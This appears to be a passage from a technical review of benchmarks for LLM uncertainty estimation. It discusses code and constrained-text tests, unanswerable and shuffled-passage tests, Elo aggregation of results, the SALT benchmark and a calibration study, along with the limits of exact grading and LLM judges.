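| Test | Label | Uncertainty should be higher when |
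|---|---|---|
| Code (BigCodeBench) | whether the program passes its tests | it fails |
| Constrained text (COLLIE) | whether the text meets every constraint | it breaks one |
| Unanswerable questions | whether the question has an answer | it has none |
| Shuffled passages | share of words moved | more words have moved |

For code and constrained text, a program grades each answer. For unanswerable questions and shuffled passages, the label describes the input, so nobody has to grade the answers.

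### Code and constrained text

BigCodeBench consists of Python programming problems. The model's code counts as correct if it passes all the unit tests, which are short checks that run the code on known inputs and inspect the results. Two programs can look entirely different and both pass, so wording doesn't affect the label. The label can still be wrong, because code can pass every test and fail on an input that the tests don't cover.

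COLLIE asks for text that meets stated constraints. It derives these constraints from real passages, which guarantees that each task has a solution. For example, a task of this kind might ask for a sentence of exactly eight words that ends in "river". A program can check this by counting the words and matching the last one, but the check doesn't measure the quality of the sentence.

Both tests assume only that uncertainty should be higher for wrong answers, as in question answering. Their exact grades can also be used to check LLM judges. On COLLIE, most judges failed to reproduce the ranking of uncertainty methods given by the exact grades, because a correct answer there doesn't have to resemble the reference. Suppose the reference for the invented task is "We walked all morning along the cold river".

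| Answer | Exact grade | Same meaning as the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever built a bridge over this river | correct | no |
| We walked all morning along the very cold river | wrong (nine words) | nearly |

A judge that checks whether an answer means the same as the reference is likely to get both wrong. Only the largest judges produced rankings that correlated with the exact one, and only with the prompt that presented the reference as an example. This result is weak evidence of how judges perform on factual questions, where a correct answer usually does agree with its reference.

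### Unanswerable questions and shuffled passages

SQuADv2, a later version of SQuAD, includes questions that the accompanying passage does not answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues used AUROC to measure whether 5,945 of these questions received higher uncertainty scores than the answerable ones. They also used Known-Unknowns, a collection of questions with no settled answer.

The reasoning is that a model is more likely to make errors on inputs unlike its training data. The stated principle is that uncertainty should be "not lower" on such inputs. A method that gives every question the same score satisfies this principle but has an AUROC of only 0.5, so the test is stricter than the principle.

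A capable model may also have good reason to be certain that a question can't be answered. If it consistently replies "The passage doesn't say", semantic entropy will be low, and the test counts that low score as an error even though the reply is right. The test therefore measures whether a method detects unanswerable questions rather than wrong answers.

For the shuffling test, they moved a chosen share s of the words in passages from SQuADv2 and CoQA, then measured how closely each method's uncertainty u followed that share:

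score = (1/N) · Σ correlation(uᵢ(s), s)

Each correlation compares versions of the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't affect it. The test assumes that damaging a passage makes errors more likely, but this may not be true for every question. If the question asks which city a character lives in and "Paris" is the only city in the passage, the model can still find the answer after every word has moved.

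### Combining the results with Elo ratings

Tests on many models and datasets produce large tables, from which readers can draw conflicting conclusions. Ielanskyi and colleagues summarize theirs with Elo ratings, a system from chess. They treat each combination of dataset and language model as a game, which the method with the higher AUROC (or correlation, in the shuffling test) wins. Every method starts with a rating R of 1,000, and the predicted chance that A beats B is

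P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A wins, it gains 2 · (1 − P) points and B loses the same number. An upset therefore changes the ratings more than an expected win does. They drew 100,000 games at random and averaged the ratings over the last 1,000.

| Rating gap | Chance that the higher-rated method wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A gap of 400 points thus means odds of about ten to one that the higher-rated method does better on a randomly drawn combination. That method may be only slightly better, because a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.2.

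Elo can use shared opponents to compare methods that researchers tested on only partly overlapping tasks. But replaying games adds no new data. The paper lists 26 combinations with a measured accuracy, nine from COLLIE and only two from TriviaQA, so an overall rating depends heavily on which tasks the experimenters included. The ratings for code are based on five models, which solved between 7% and 35% of the problems. Elo also can't remove a grader's bias from the results it combines.

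### What the ratings showed

No method was best on every kind of task. Simple methods were competitive in many settings, especially outside question answering. On code, for example, the sequence probability of the greedy answer did well, along with EigenScore. P(True) did not stand out anywhere. Weighting tokens by their importance to the meaning usually made results worse.

A method that assigned random scores served as a baseline. Its rating was high for pretrained models without instruction tuning, which means the real methods barely beat random scoring on those models.

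Ielanskyi and colleagues also conclude that length normalization hurt in practically every setting except the shuffling test, where it helped both perplexity and semantic entropy. They leave the cause open. Their question-answering results, described earlier, only partly fit this conclusion. Perplexity did worse than sequence probability, but semantic entropy did better with length normalization than without.

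### Long answers with one correct wording

Amit and colleagues designed their benchmark, SALT, for answers with many parts, some right and some wrong. A program generates each problem together with its only correct answer, so experimenters can create problems that no model saw in training. The main results come from 55 models and six tasks.

| Task | What the model must write | Units graded |
|---|---|---|
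| DNA translation | the complement of each letter in a sequence | 28,972 |
| Kronecker product | every entry of a large matrix | 8,618 |
| First-order logic | the truth values that follow from given formulas | 8,410 |
| Word collection | all words of one category in a passage, in order | 6,000 |
| Code | the output of a Python function | 1,934 |
| Matrix multiplication | every entry of the product | 863 |

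The model puts its final answer between markers. A program splits the answer into units, such as matrix entries, and compares each with the unit at the same position in the correct answer. The program can also grade whole lines, such as matrix rows. Results are averages over the six tasks, so the many DNA units don't dominate them.

The sum of a unit's token log-probabilities, which orders units exactly as sequence probability does, gave the best AUROC for both single units and lines. Several scores based on token probabilities were nearly tied on calibration. Token-probability scores beat both P(True) and stated confidence on ranking and calibration. The comparison included no method that uses sampled answers or hidden states, so it doesn't show how semantic entropy or a trained probe would have done.

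Locating errors within an answer was hard for all methods. When Amit and colleagues compared only units from the same answer, AUROC for many models was between 0.45 and 0.70. Pooling units from all answers makes the task easier, because a method can then raise its AUROC by separating harder problems from easier ones. Ranking worked better for lines than for single units.

Reasoning improved accuracy but made confidence scores worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The size of this effect is unclear, since the main text reports a 23.3% drop in AUROC and the appendix a median drop of about 5% for reasoning models. Both figures compare models that make different mistakes. If reasoning removes mostly the errors that are easy to detect, AUROC can fall even if the confidence scores are just as informative about the remaining errors as before.

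The benchmark's 54,797 units carry less information than the same number of separate answers would, because an early mistake makes later mistakes more likely. In an experiment on the DNA task, replacing correct earlier letters with wrong ones lowered the probability of a correct next letter by 0.23 on average, and correcting wrong letters raised it by 0.12.

### Exact checks still need a rule

Comparing units by position can mark correct units wrong when the model leaves one out. If the correct list is "red blue red green" and the model writes "red red green", the program marks the second "red" and "green" wrong, although the model's only mistake was to leave out "blue". A method that assigns high confidence to "green" then loses credit.

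Amit and colleagues also tried aligning the two sequences before comparing them, which raised measured accuracy on all tasks, especially logic. They kept the stricter rule for their main results because a correct number in the wrong cell of a matrix is still a mistake. This is reasonable for matrices but less so for lists of words. An exact check always gives the same grade, but someone still has to decide what should count as correct. If the rule is wrong for the purpose, its errors can be correlated with uncertainty scores, just as any other grader's can. Here the errors all fall after an omission, which could favor methods whose uncertainty rises towards the end of an answer.

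### Free reasoning with a checkable conclusion

A third design lets the model reason at length and checks only its conclusion. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses from 12 models to science and mathematics questions with multiple-choice or numerical answers in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They used 250 questions per set and drew ten responses to each prompt. For multiple-choice questions, they prompted the model separately for each of the four options to reason about whether that option was correct. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

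They compared the calibration of four methods:

| Method | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | a few high values, largely unrelated to accuracy |
| P(True) | close to 1 for many models, whether or not the answer was right |
| Claim-conditioned probability | close to 0 |
| Answer consistency | rose with accuracy and was well calibrated |

Answer consistency is the share of the ten responses that reach the same conclusion. Claim-conditioned probability uses an entailment model to judge whether each token's likely alternatives would change the meaning, then multiplies the resulting confidences. In a long response, the product is close to zero. With a confidence of 0.99 per token, it is 0.0066 after 500 tokens. This makes the method badly calibrated, but it can still rank answers well. Müller and colleagues did not use AUROC, which measures ranking, as a criterion, so their results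 don't contradict the finding that token probabilities rank answers well on SALT.

The format also affects what answer consistency measures. Three of the four options are normally wrong, so a model that answered "no" to every option would be right 75% of the time and perfectly consistent. Good calibration on these yes-or-no judgments may not extend to open answers, where a program would first have to decide which answers mean the same thing.

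The grading also still relies on a language model, which extracts the conclusion from each response using a follow-up prompt. To check this step, Müller and colleagues had three different models judge 10,000 responses to questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and all three agreed on 97.74% of them. Extracting a conclusion is much easier than judging a free-form answer, but the three models could have made the same mistakes, and the check did not cover the harder questions with physical units.

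### Whether the rankings carry over

Evidence gives reason to doubt that tests on matrices or code are relevant to choosing an uncertainty method for open factual questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that different tasks favor different methods. Amit and colleagues checked whether SALT's ranking of scores based on token probabilities holds on other tests. SALT's line-level AUROC ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with the ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, but agreed only weakly with the ranking on MMLU-Pro. The agreement was weak even though SALT and MMLU-Pro rank language models similarly by accuracy (a correlation of 0.84).

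If the scores on MMLU-Pro covered only a one-token answer letter, that may partly explain the weak agreement. Six of the eight scores, including perplexity and the sum of log-probabilities, would then put the answers in the same order, so any differences in rank among those six would be meaningless.

Another, more basic reason to expect rankings to change is that each SALT problem has one correct wording, so a low probability can't simply mean that the model had several good ways to phrase its answer. In open questions, a low probability often does mean this, and semantic entropy was designed to deal with it. A test without paraphrases removes this weakness of sequence probability, so it would reveal little of semantic entropy's advantage.

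Müller and colleagues defend exact tasks by arguing that grading open answers adds a second source of error, and that the model's miscalibration then can't be separated from the grader's noise. This argument is stronger for calibration than for AUROC, because independent grading errors don't change how methods rank by AUROC.

When grading errors depend on the methods' scores, neither a graded test nor an exact test is enough to choose a method for open questions. In a graded test, the errors can reverse the ranking of two methods, no matter how many questions are added. An exact test on code avoids these errors, but its ranking helps only if it also holds for open questions, and exact tests alone can't show that it does.

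Exact tests can still refute a claim that a method works in general, because nobody can blame a poor result on a noisy judge. They also suit anyone who will use the method on code or calculations. Questions whose answers have a standard form, such as the year the Suez Canal opened, would be a closer substitute for tests of factual knowledge. A program could check a year exactly if the model puts it in a marked box. But such a test would leave out names, explanations and other answers with many possible phrasings.
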